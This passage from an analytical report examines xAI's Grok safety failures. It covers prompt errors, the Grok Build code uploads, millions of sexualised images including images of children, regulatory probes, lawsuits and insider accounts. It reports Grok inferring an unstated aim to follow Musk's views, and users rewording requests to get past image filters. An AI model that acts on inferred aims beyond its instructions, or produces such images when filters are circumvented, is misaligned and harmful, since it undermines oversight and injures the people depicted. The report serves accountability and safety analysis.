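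xAI stopped the uploads within about a day by changing a setting on its servers. At first it gave no public explanation, and CyberInsider noted that the company could reverse the change at any time. Musk then promised to delete everything that users had uploaded, and on 15 July xAI published the tool's entire code. Willison looked through it and found that the upload functions were still there but disabled.

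xAI said it had kept data by default during an early test period and had respected the choice of anyone who turned uploads off. But Noqta reports that turning off a setting called "Improve the model" did not stop the uploads. Both statements could be true if a different, less visible setting controlled them, but few users would have known to look for it. xAI did not explain why it needed whole projects.

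Publishing the code was a generous response that lets outsiders check what the tool does now, but not whether xAI deleted the data. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) pointed out that deletion would not make exposed passwords safe again, so customers might have to replace them. The uploads were also a different kind of failure from a bad line in a prompt, because someone at xAI had built the upload system and turned it on by default.

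### Carelessness or quick correction?

xAI's defenders have a reasonable case. The company reversed the February edit at once, fixed the May failure in hours, and in July published the exact lines it blamed, with an apology. Most developers keep their system prompts secret, as Neumann and colleagues found, so outsiders could not have examined a similar mistake elsewhere as closely. Rivals make such mistakes too. OpenAI had to edit a system prompt in 2025 after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users.

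xAI deserves credit for its speed. But quick correction does not explain why users or outside researchers kept finding the problems first, or why the system prompt failed three times in five months. The remedy after February did not prevent May, and the remedies after May did not prevent July. The danger was not new either. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay within a day, after users had goaded it into praising Hitler.

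The missing precautions were also cheap, and xAI could easily have paid for them. It could have required a second approval for every change that reached the prompt, tested each change on a small share of replies, and had another model check replies for hate speech before they appeared. On the evening of 8 July, xAI said that it had taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts, which suggests that it had no effective check of that kind until then.

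Carelessness therefore explains the record better than bad luck does, at least up to July 2025. Lack of money explains almost none of it. Musk's control of the company explains more, because the July edits followed his public complaints about Grok's politics, and several of the other failures favoured him or echoed his views. This doesn't prove that he ordered any particular change, and Babuschkin denied that he ordered the one in February.

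### Severe risks

An antisemitic post is not evidence that Grok would help somebody build a weapon, because developers use different safeguards for the two problems, and one can be strong while the other is weak. In the outside tests of May 2026, Grok 4.3 was among the best models at refusing dangerous virology questions but among the worst at resisting attacks on agents.

The incidents are better evidence of how xAI runs its systems. A biology filter is also software around a model, and a faulty update could disable it just as the July update restored old instructions. If xAI again took 16 hours to respond, people could get dangerous answers in the meantime. xAI could delete Grok's posts about Hitler, but it could not take back a method for making a pathogen from someone who had saved it. Noticing faults quickly therefore matters even more for severe risks than it did on X.

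Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions are the most relevant to loss of control, because the model inferred an aim that nobody had written down and acted on it. Users could see the searches, and xAI corrected the behaviour with a few sentences, so this was nothing like a system resisting its developer. A similar inference could be harder to spot in an agent that works for hours on its own. The Grok Build uploads are weaker evidence, even though they included a file that the agent was told to leave alone, because ordinary code sent the files rather than the model.

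Counting scandals is also a poor way to compare developers. Most rival chatbots answer in private, so Grok's failures are more likely to become known.

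## The sexualised images of 2025 and 2026, and what regulators did

Grok's best-measured public failure involved images. In late December 2025, Musk announced that Grok would let X users edit any image on the platform with one click. Users could also reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok's account to change it, for example by putting the woman in a bikini. The altered picture then appeared under her post.

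Users had made such requests before. In August, xAI had introduced a "Spicy Mode" on Grok's website for nudity and other adult content. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics, reports that users of X increasingly asked the Grok account to undress people during December. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top.

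Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that. In the next nine days it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis.

### What the pictures showed

AI Forensics made the first systematic count. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 of Grok's images without filtering for content and had one of Google's Gemini models describe the people in them. A manual check of 100 images gave the same proportions. The Times reporters used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images and a second to judge whether each image was sexual, then reviewed a selection themselves. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online hate, published the largest estimate in *Grok floods X with sexualized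 images of women and children* (2026). It drew a random sample from all the images Grok had made on X over 11 days.

| Count | Dates | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December – 1 January | 20,000 | People in underwear, bikinis or similar | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
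| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December – 8 January | 20,000 | Photorealistic sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65%, or 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Bouchaud found that 81% of the images of people in minimal clothing showed women, and 81% of 53% is 43%, close to the Times figure. The center's higher share includes men and children, and covers sexual poses as well as clothing.

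Musk sued the center in 2023 over its research on X, so it has reason to dislike him. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending when the center published its count. Two other groups found similar results, so the center probably did not exaggerate much.

Copyleaks, a company that sells AI detection, saw roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. The center's estimate works out at 190 a minute, but Copyleaks watched only part of the stream, called its figure conservative, and tried to count only images made without consent.

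### From a sample to three million

The center found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample of 20,000, which is 64.975%. Its published totals imply that Grok made about 4.62 million images in the period. The estimate is therefore:

0.64975 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

In other words, each image in the sample stands for about 231 others like it. A different random sample would have given a slightly different share, and the usual measure of that variation is the standard error:

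√(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0034

Doubling this gives a margin of about 0.7 percentage points either way, or about 31,000 images, so sampling error hardly affects the result.

Errors in sorting the images could change the total about ten times as much as sampling error could. The center used an AI tool with an F1 score of 95%. This score combines precision (P), the share of flagged images that met the definition, with recall (R), the share of images meeting the definition that the tool flagged. The formula is F1 = 2PR/(P + R). If both rates were 95%, false alarms and misses would cancel out and the total would stay at three million. But the tool would get the same score if it caught every image that met the definition and only 90.5% of its flags were correct, and the true total would then be 2.7 million. If every flag were correct but the tool caught only 90.5% of the images that met the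 definition, the true total would be 3.3 million.

Neither calculation addresses consent, the hardest problem. The center did not have the users' requests or the original photographs, so its three million includes some pictures of people who asked to see themselves in swimwear, pictures that were already sexual before Grok edited them, and pictures of people who do not exist. Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, writes of millions of non-consensual images. That may be right, but none of the three counts measured consent.

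Bouchaud's data suggest that lack of consent was common. About 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person addressing Grok had not written the original post. These figures cover every kind of request to Grok, though, including questions. Only 6% of the images showed public figures whom Gemini could identify, so most of the people in them were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

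### Images of children

The center found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample. It used AI to help find them, and staff then checked that each person was clearly under 18. Scaling up in the same way gives an estimate of 23,338. Because the sample contained so few of these images, chance affects this estimate more, and a reasonable range is about 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition still includes swimwear, so the count may include images that a court would not find illegal. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The count could also be too low, because the staff left out teenagers who might have been adults.

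Gemini classified 2% of the images in Bouchaud's sample as showing someone aged 18 or under, whatever they were wearing. Bouchaud examined those by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the sample, compared with the center's 0.5%. The two samples overlap for only four days, and Bouchaud's count depends on Gemini having classified ages correctly. Bouchaud's share would still amount to about 7,000 images over the center's 11 days.

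Some of the teenagers had posted ordinary photographs of themselves and asked Grok for a harmless edit, such as showing them as a ballerina. Other users then replied with sexual requests, and Grok carried them out. On 15 January, 29% of the images of children in the center's sample were still publicly accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Counts of images on X also leave out those made in Grok's app. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, found sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13 that people had made with the app.

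### What xAI changed, and what testers found

By 6 January, X seemed to be blocking some requests, but users got round the limits by rewording them, according to Copyleaks' *Follow-Up* (2026).

X made its first clear restriction on 8 January (9 January in Europe), when it limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. The number of images dropped sharply. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards, and complained that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". The paywall had some value as a safeguard, because payment details make offenders easier to trace, but subscribers could still use Grok to make images that undressed strangers.

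On 14 January X announced a second restriction, which would stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The rule applied to paying subscribers too, according to PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'*. AI Forensics found that people in minimal clothing appeared in fewer than 10% of images on 13 and 14 January, down from about half. The paywall alone doesn't explain the drop well, because it reduced how many images people made but gave subscribers no reason to ask for different ones. xAI had probably begun filtering requests before X announced the rule.

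When the Times reporters tested the account after the announcement, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rule did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, often much more explicit than anything on X. AI Forensics passed images of suspected minors to the French authorities. Reuters later found that Grok would still produce sexualised pictures of people even when users said the people pictured had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

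By June the situation had improved but was still poor. The technology magazine WIRED found sexualised deepfakes of famous women, including at least one politician, on Grok's site. Users often got them by describing a scene indirectly. But researchers told WIRED that the new filters had apparently reduced "undressing" pictures of real people, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Users on Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining about the filters, which suggests that the filters had some effect.

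### The argument that users are responsible

On 3 January Musk wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. xAI's terms of service also make users responsible for what Grok produces for them. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports that the company sued a user in July 2026. In November xAI blamed "bad actors" who had found ways to misuse Grok, and said that it had promptly tightened its protections.

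The users who made these requests do bear responsibility, and the police can find some of them. American police have arrested several people for making abuse images with Grok, in some cases after a report from X, according to Masnick and Bode of Techdirt. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* found that a few prolific accounts made a substantial share of the abusive posts on 7 January. It also found at least partial location data for 20 of the worst offenders.

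However, a user's guilt does not excuse the company. An ordinary social network only hosts fakes that users have made elsewhere, whereas Grok made these pictures and published them from its own account. AI Forensics points out that simple requests were enough and users did not have to get round any safeguard, so xAI could have foreseen the result. The phrase "bad actors" also fits the numbers badly, since about 8,500 people had requested the 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample, roughly half of which showed people in minimal clothing. A few people may have been responsible for much of the worst abuse, but many others took part.

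xAI could also say that it wanted a more permissive product than its rivals. Musk has said that Grok may allow nudity at the level of an R-rated film. Adults can reasonably want that, and a company can offer it with invented characters without letting anyone edit a stranger's photograph. X's own rule of 14 January separated the two.

### A known risk with a cheap remedy

xAI could not reasonably have been surprised. Websites for sexual deepfakes had existed for years, and one of the largest forums hosted 43,000 such videos of about 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. xAI had signed the safety chapter of the European code of practice, which names child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images among the risks that a developer should identify. AI Forensics notes that X had described generative AI as a significant source of risk in its reports to the European Union, though without naming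 Grok.

xAI already had many of the means to limit the damage. ChatGPT filters unsafe requests before it makes a picture, and Google's Nano Banana image tool prohibits sexually explicit content. The Centre for Information Resilience found that abuse of both was far less visible than abuse of Grok, and concluded that even basic safeguards can work. This comparison makes the rivals look somewhat better than they are, because people mostly use their tools in private.

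The stronger evidence comes from X, where the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to under a tenth in roughly two weeks, without a new Grok model. If xAI could make that change during a scandal, it could have made most of it before launch. A short trial with a few hundred obvious requests would have shown that it was needed. Money was not the obstacle, since xAI announced a $20 billion funding round that same month.

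Safeguards might have reduced the attention X received. Nikita Bier, its head of product, wrote on 6 January that four days of heavy traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images, and other news may have contributed. Dupré reports that Musk first reacted to the pictures with laughter and later praised the growth in users. The cost-of-delay account predicts carelessness in this situation, where precautions are cheap but popularity is valuable. The account based on founder control also fits, because Musk personally promoted the trend.

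xAI's safety framework offered little protection. The December 2025 version dealt with catastrophic risks, so the company could have followed every line of it and still launched the editing feature unchanged.

### Blocks and investigations

Malaysia and Indonesia acted fastest, and had both temporarily blocked Grok by 12 January. India's technology ministry ordered X to remove unlawful content, review how Grok worked and was governed, and report back, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

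Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. On 3 February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The Act limits what Ofcom can do about chatbots that are separate from a social network, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Ofcom could therefore examine the pictures on X but had much less power over the standalone Grok app, where users made the most explicit ones. In February and March its researchers used their own accounts to test X and the version of Grok on it.

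Ofcom has made no finding about the images. It published its latest account of the case on 14 October in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that accounts without age checks could still reach pornography on X in certain conditions, a problem it described as not directly related to the Grok reports. X fixed this, and Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. If Ofcom concludes that X probably broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let the company reply before deciding. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases Ofcom can ask a court to block access to a site.

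The European Commission ordered X on 8 January 2026 to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. On 26 January it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The investigation covers whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission wrote that those risks "seem to have materialised", which is a reason to investigate but not a finding that X broke the law.

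Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that none of X's three annual risk reports under that law assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". In her view, each version of Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it. AI Forensics thinks the law does not currently cover Grok's website and apps. The Commission's decision could settle that question, but the Commission had not issued it as of early December 2026.

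A breach could cost X up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Politis' *'X' Rated*. Based on 2025 revenue, that would be about $190 million if the Commission counted only SpaceX's AI segment, or $1.1 billion if it counted the whole group. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other matters, including its account verification marks. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule before it had enforced its existing ones.

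French prosecutors began looking into the deepfakes on 2 January, as part of a wider case against X. Vergnolle links to a March report in Le Monde that the prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. No court has upheld that suspicion.

Canada's privacy commissioner has gone further than Ofcom or the Commission. In preliminary findings published shortly before SpaceX's stock listing in June, the commissioner said xAI may have broken federal privacy law by failing to build in adequate protections from the start, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). The commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked.

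### The lawsuits

People in the pictures have sued too. Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued in January over deepfakes of her. Three teenagers in Tennessee sued after abusers turned school photographs of one of them into illegal sexual images. In September a survivor of child abuse alleged that Grok had used photographs of her to generate new illegal images. Musk denied knowing that Grok had ever produced "any naked underage images" (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*). His denial covers only naked images, but most of the images of girls that Bouchaud found showed them in bikinis or transparent clothes.

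California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January. Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. According to KSL's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users to a lagging product. Virginia also argues that the companies' statements in January misled the public, because people could still make the same images in the app. Both complaints rely heavily on news reports, so they add less new evidence than their length suggests.

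One of Virginia's claims quotes instructions that xAI had published, so it is easier to check than most. In them, xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage. That is true in ordinary English, but in an image tool with few other limits on sexual content, the guidance removed a simple reason to refuse.

On 1 December 2026, New Mexico sued Musk personally, along with SpaceX, X and xAI. The state alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualised images of adults and children in New Mexico without their consent, and that managers dismissed warnings from employees, testers and users (Faisal, *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children*, 2026). It wants a court order against deceptive and unfair practices, the surrender of profits, and $5,000 for each wilful violation (Bot Mutiny, *New Mexico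 Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok*, 2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

If the court counted each image as one violation, the penalty for 60 images would be $300,000, a negligible sum for a company of this size. Penalties for each user whom the companies misled, or having to surrender profits, could cost far more. In May SpaceX told prospective investors that it had set aside $530 million for current legal complaints, only some of which concern Grok.

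## What Musk, staff and former staff have said

Outsiders can't easily check New Mexico's claim that managers dismissed warnings about Grok's images, because model cards and benchmarks don't record what employees told their managers. Employees can report such conversations, and since the autumn of 2025 several have described how xAI handled safety. Musk has been explaining his own thinking for much longer. But most of them have something to gain or lose, so their accounts need more checking than a test score that anyone can reproduce.

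### Musk's warnings and the call for a pause

In October 2014 Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably the biggest threat to humanity's existence, and compared building it to summoning a demon. He has since put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10% to 20%. In March 2023 he and other signatories of an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.

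Musk founded xAI in the same month he signed the letter. This did not strictly contradict the letter, because Grok-1, released that November, was weaker than GPT-4 on xAI's own benchmarks. But a pause would also have given a new company time to catch up, so his signature is consistent with both sincere fear and commercial interest.

### Why he built AI anyway

Musk said in July 2023 that he would pause the most advanced AI if he could, but that a pause was not realistic. The best case for xAI is that if other companies will build powerful AI whatever he does, staying out would not prevent it and would leave the design to people he trusts less. A company at the frontier can also try out safer methods, and governments are more likely to listen to it.

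Whether that justifies another developer depends on how much the newcomer speeds up the rest. Suppose that without xAI, the first company to build a very powerful AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Musk's version would be safer, at 10%, and he has a one-in-three chance of finishing first. But his entry makes everyone hurry, which adds five percentage points to every company's risk. The overall risk with xAI in the race is then:

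(1/3 × 15%) + (2/3 × 25%) ≈ 21.7%

In this example, humanity is slightly worse off even though Musk's AI is the safest. His entry reduces the risk only if his chance of winning, multiplied by his AI's safety advantage, is greater than the risk that the extra competition adds. Here that product is 3.3 points and the added risk is five. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the argument fails if his AI is no safer than the others.

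### The theory of a truth-seeking AI

Musk has a theory of why his AI would be safer. He told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in April 2023 that an AI that wants to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out people, because they are an interesting part of it. He also argues that nobody should force an AI to lie, and often cites HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills its crew after receiving orders to hide the purpose of their mission.

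The point about lying is good, because training an AI to say things it doesn't believe could teach it to deceive its supervisors too. Curiosity offers much less protection. Biologists find mice interesting and still dissect them, and an AI that wanted to study humanity might need only a few of us. Musk would also need a way to train an AI to seek the truth, since telling it to do so is not enough.

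Nolan connects Musk's idea of a "maximally truth-seeking" AI with Grok's looser guardrails. A model that declines to explain how to grow a pathogen has not lied, but someone who sees refusals as a way of hiding the truth will think a model that refuses less is more honest.

xAI could act on the sound part of the theory cheaply, but its record is mixed. It left lines that reduced lying out of Grok 4 Fast's system prompt, and Grok 4.3 did poorly on the MASK honesty test, though Grok 4.5 was fairly truthful about its own coding work. A company that believed honesty was the key to human survival would probably have made more effort before the summer of 2026.

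### Musk's remarks in August 2026

After SpaceX bought Cursor, Musk told its staff that AI will inevitably become too advanced for people to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) repeats these remarks from The Information's report on the company meeting. Landymore objects that if nobody can control such an AI, it hardly matters who builds it.

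Musk's position is somewhat more coherent than that. Parents lose control of their children but still influence the adults they become, and Musk may think the same is true of an AI whose first developer gave it a love of truth. But Landymore also points out that Musk did not argue that only his company could be trusted to build AI safely, a claim his argument depends on.

The remarks suggest what the race model calls high enmity, which makes a team less careful. If people are certain to lose control eventually, precautions may also seem pointless. Musk signed the White House accord in September, but its four layers of control do not include a slower pace.

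### How many people worked on safety

The best-known account of xAI's safety staff is the Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, which is based on documents and interviews with people who knew the company from inside, some of them anonymous because they feared for their careers. Two of the sources said that the team responsible for preventing major harms, such as the use of Grok to build cyberweapons, had two or three members for most of 2025. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams.

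Devin Kim, an engineer who worked at xAI from 2024 until September 2025, gave a similar number under his own name. He told New York City Council in October 2026 that three of the company's 200 technical employees, or 1.5%, worked on safety training while he was there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. He and the Post's sources may not have counted exactly the same jobs, and engineers on other teams may have done some safety work. Even three times that number would be very small for a company training one of the most capable models in the world.

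These accounts bear directly on the idea that wealth makes an AI developer careful. Thirty safety researchers at $1 million a year each would have cost $30 million, about 0.6% of what SpaceX's AI segment spent on research and development in 2025. If the accounts are right, xAI had the money for a proper safety team and chose not to hire one.

### "Everyone's job is safety"

When former employees complained in February 2026 that the safety team barely existed, Musk answered that "everyone's job is safety". He called separate safety departments powerless and said companies set them up to calm outsiders. He also said that Tesla and SpaceX made the safest cars and rockets without such a department.

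He has a point about powerless safety departments. A team that can't delay a release may do little except make a company look responsible, and engineers who answer for their own work may be more careful than those who leave safety to somebody else.

But rockets are a poor comparison. SpaceX's engineers have a strong reason to prevent explosions, which are public and destroy the company's own hardware. A company may never find out that its chatbot helped a stranger plan an attack. Testing for that kind of danger also takes specialists, and an engineer with a product to ship is unlikely to do it in their spare time.

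In 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 workplace injuries at SpaceX that had not been public before, including amputations and one death, and some employees blamed a lax safety culture. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) repeats those findings and adds that SpaceX has defended its safety record in court filings and elsewhere. Factory injuries are weak evidence about whether a rocket is reliable, but they suggest that making safety everyone's job doesn't always work.

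xAI doesn't seem to have followed Musk's principle consistently. It was trying to hire more safety experts early in 2026, according to The Independent, and by October a company official was telling the city council about its safety team.

### Who left, and why

Three people with safety jobs left xAI in the weeks before the image scandal. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* names them as Vincent Stark, head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety work on post-training and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's personality and behaviour. Intelligibberish is a small website and not a strong source, but all three announced their departures on X. The Nation (2026) also mentions that several trust and safety employees had recently left an already small team.

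The three departures suggest that xAI had even fewer experienced safety staff than usual when it let users edit any picture on X. If the Post's count is right, the company may have lost most of its safety team. None of the three gave a reason for leaving, so their departures are not evidence that they objected to anything.

Founders left soon afterwards. Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus* that half of the founding team had gone by 11 February 2026. By mid-March, nine of Musk's 11 co-founders had left. One of them, Toby Pohlen, had spent only a few weeks in charge of Macrohard, a project to build an AI agent that could do any office job. xAI reportedly paused the project when he left (Fortune, 2026). About a dozen senior engineers had already gone.

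Musk wrote that xAI "had to part with some people" in a reorganisation meant to make it faster. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that two former employees gave The Verge, a technology news site, a different explanation. One said many people had become disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and lack of safety standards. They were also frustrated that Grok had not caught up with its rivals, a complaint unrelated to safety.

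There are also more ordinary explanations for the departures. In *The SpaceXAI Exodus*, Wayt counted more than 50 researchers and engineers who had left the Grok teams since SpaceX bought xAI, and found that Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines were hiring some of them. Skilled AI researchers get generous offers, and a takeover is a natural time to accept one. Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start an investment firm with an interest in AI safety, and he spoke warmly of Musk when he left. The departures are good evidence that xAI was a turbulent place to work, but weak evidence about its safety.

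### Accounts of pressure to loosen safeguards

Several insiders went further and said Musk wanted weaker safeguards. One of The Verge's sources called safety "a dead org at xAI". According to Futurism's *Safety Last*, the other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". The source also said Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he regarded safety as a kind of censorship. "Zero" is an exaggeration, since by then xAI had biology filters that later did well in an outside test. The claim about Musk's attitude is more believable, because it matches his public complaints that Grok was too politically correct.

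The Post's sources described a commercial motive. According to heise online's *Media report*, two employees told the newspaper that Musk began pushing to make Grok more popular after he left his government post in May 2025. The Independent's summary of the claims says he told engineers to embrace sexual features that would keep users hooked, including AI girlfriends and boyfriends. The strategy may have worked, since Grok rose to sixth place among free iPhone apps in the United States early in 2026.

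Two of the Post's sources said safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers, in meetings and in messages, that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. Written warnings would be much better evidence than memories, and the lawsuits over the images may bring them out. There had been public warnings too. Tangermann recounts in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* that former workers told Business Insider in the autumn of 2025 that they had come across AI-generated child abuse material at xAI. They spoke months before the scandal, so they could not have been adjusting their stories to fit it.

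### Dan Hendrycks

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the best-known safety expert with a formal link to xAI, became an adviser when Musk announced the company in 2023. He took a salary of one dollar and no shares, so he had little financial reason to defend the company.

Hendrycks's influence is easiest to see in xAI's written policies. He helped create several of the benchmarks in its first three frameworks, including MASK and WMDP. His influence on release decisions is harder to find. For example, he said that xAI had tested Grok 4, but the company launched it without publishing the results. He was an unpaid adviser, and nothing public suggests that he had the power to stop a launch.

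In early June 2026 Hendrycks's organisation appointed Devin Kim, whom xAI had fired, as its president. Hendrycks knew xAI well, so the appointment suggests that he took Kim seriously. It also means that Kim is not a neutral witness, because the organisation campaigns on the dangers of AI.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in California on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX listed its shares. He had worked on post-training, the stage where developers teach a model how to behave, and xAI had promoted him to a leading position within months.

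According to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, Kim says he complained repeatedly that xAI's neglect of safety made it almost certain to break the law, in ways ranging from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He says his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safeguards he wanted and abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety.

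In the complaint, Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored Musk's instructions. Mullick (2026), in *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*, also notes that the filing focuses on Ba, whom Kim accuses of putting rapid progress ahead of safety. Kim's account conflicts with what The Verge's sources said about Musk. Both could be partly right if Musk wanted tests for weapons and hacking but disliked limits on what Grok could say. If Kim is right, though, founder control did not work as the theory suggests, because Ba did not follow the founder's instructions.

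Kim wants compensation, punitive damages and a declaration that the companies broke California's laws on retaliation. To win, he will need to show that his warnings were a reason for his dismissal. Showing that they were correct would not be enough, because an employer can have a legitimate reason to fire someone who is right about safety. The timing supports Kim if the presentation was already arranged, and calendars and emails should show whether it was.

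xAI and SpaceX did not respond to Reuters when Kim sued, and they have given no detailed public answer since. No ruling on his claims had been reported by early December 2026. Ba has left the company, and his version of events isn't public.

### The New York hearings

The New York City Council asked the main AI developers to testify about safety in October 2026. According to Stan (2026) in *These firms owe it to the public*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to appear under oath, but the council had to subpoena SpaceXAI. The company still missed the hearing on 5 October. It sent a witness on 16 October, after the council threatened further legal action.

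Kim also testified that day. He said he had built systems used to train Grok and had warned that it could help people make bombs and biological weapons. He said his boss told him that work on AI safety was useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, adds that Kim described pressure from the company to bypass safety features. The boss's alleged remark resembles what Musk told Cursor's staff in August, but the resemblance is only weak evidence that people at xAI talked this way, because Kim testified after Musk's remarks had been reported.

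The company's witness was Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager who deals with governments. She testified that she did not know about Kim's dismissal or his allegations. The council's Speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters she believed this was a lie. Menin offered no proof, and a manager in government relations may well know nothing about an engineer's dismissal a year earlier. Still, it is odd that nobody had prepared her, since the lawsuit had been public for four months. Either way, SpaceXAI passed up a chance to contradict Kim under oath.

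Menin said she had used Grok to make a sexualised image of herself within seconds, and asked how that was possible if the company had strict controls. Castillo Madrid replied that the safety team could look into it, according to The Riverdale Press' *Unable to produce answers to basic questions* (2026). The image shows that the safeguards could still fail nine months after X promised to stop such edits, though a single image doesn't show how often they fail.

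The council members were promoting new laws, which gave them a reason to be harsh. One bill would give whistleblowers a share of any penalties that an AI company pays. That could bring out evidence that employees are now too frightened to share, but it would also pay people to make accusations.

### How far the accounts support one another

The claim that xAI had only two or three safety staff is less well supported than its many appearances suggest. Heise online and The Independent both took it from the Post, which got it from two unnamed people. Kim's testimony is the only other account with a similar number, and readers can't tell whether Kim or one of his close colleagues was a source for the Post. The stories about "zero safety" also go back to the same two people who spoke to The Verge.

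Reporters also hear mostly from unhappy people. Dozens of people have left xAI, and only a handful have criticised its safety work in public. Some of the others may have thought it was fine, but their silence is weak evidence of that, because they may have signed confidentiality agreements or own SpaceX shares that would lose value in a scandal.

The accounts are most convincing where they fit facts nobody disputes. A company with three safety staff would probably publish its safety reports late, copy sentences from one to the next and leave users to discover its mistakes, and xAI did all three. They are much less reliable about motives. Kim blames Ba, The Verge's source blames Musk, and Musk says he wanted a faster company.

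### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX had strong legal reasons to be frank in its prospectus, because investors can sue a company that hides important risks. In the first public version, in May 2026, SpaceX warned that xAI faced regulatory risk from the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and a similar law in New York. It also singled out Grok's "Spicy Mode", according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). SpaceX said the mode carried "heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", and that offering it could lead to lawsuits and regulatory action.

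The warning in the prospectus shows that the company's leaders understood the problem. They described it accurately to prospective investors four months after the scandal, while xAI still offered the mode to its users. The warning is not an admission of wrongdoing, since lawyers list every risk they can think of in a prospectus.

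## Comparing xAI with other developers: do resources track safety grades?

A test of whether richer developers tend to be more careful requires a safety grade and a measure of resources for each of several companies. The Future of Life Institute has published the most detailed grades, in four editions of its AI Safety Index.

### How the index is graded

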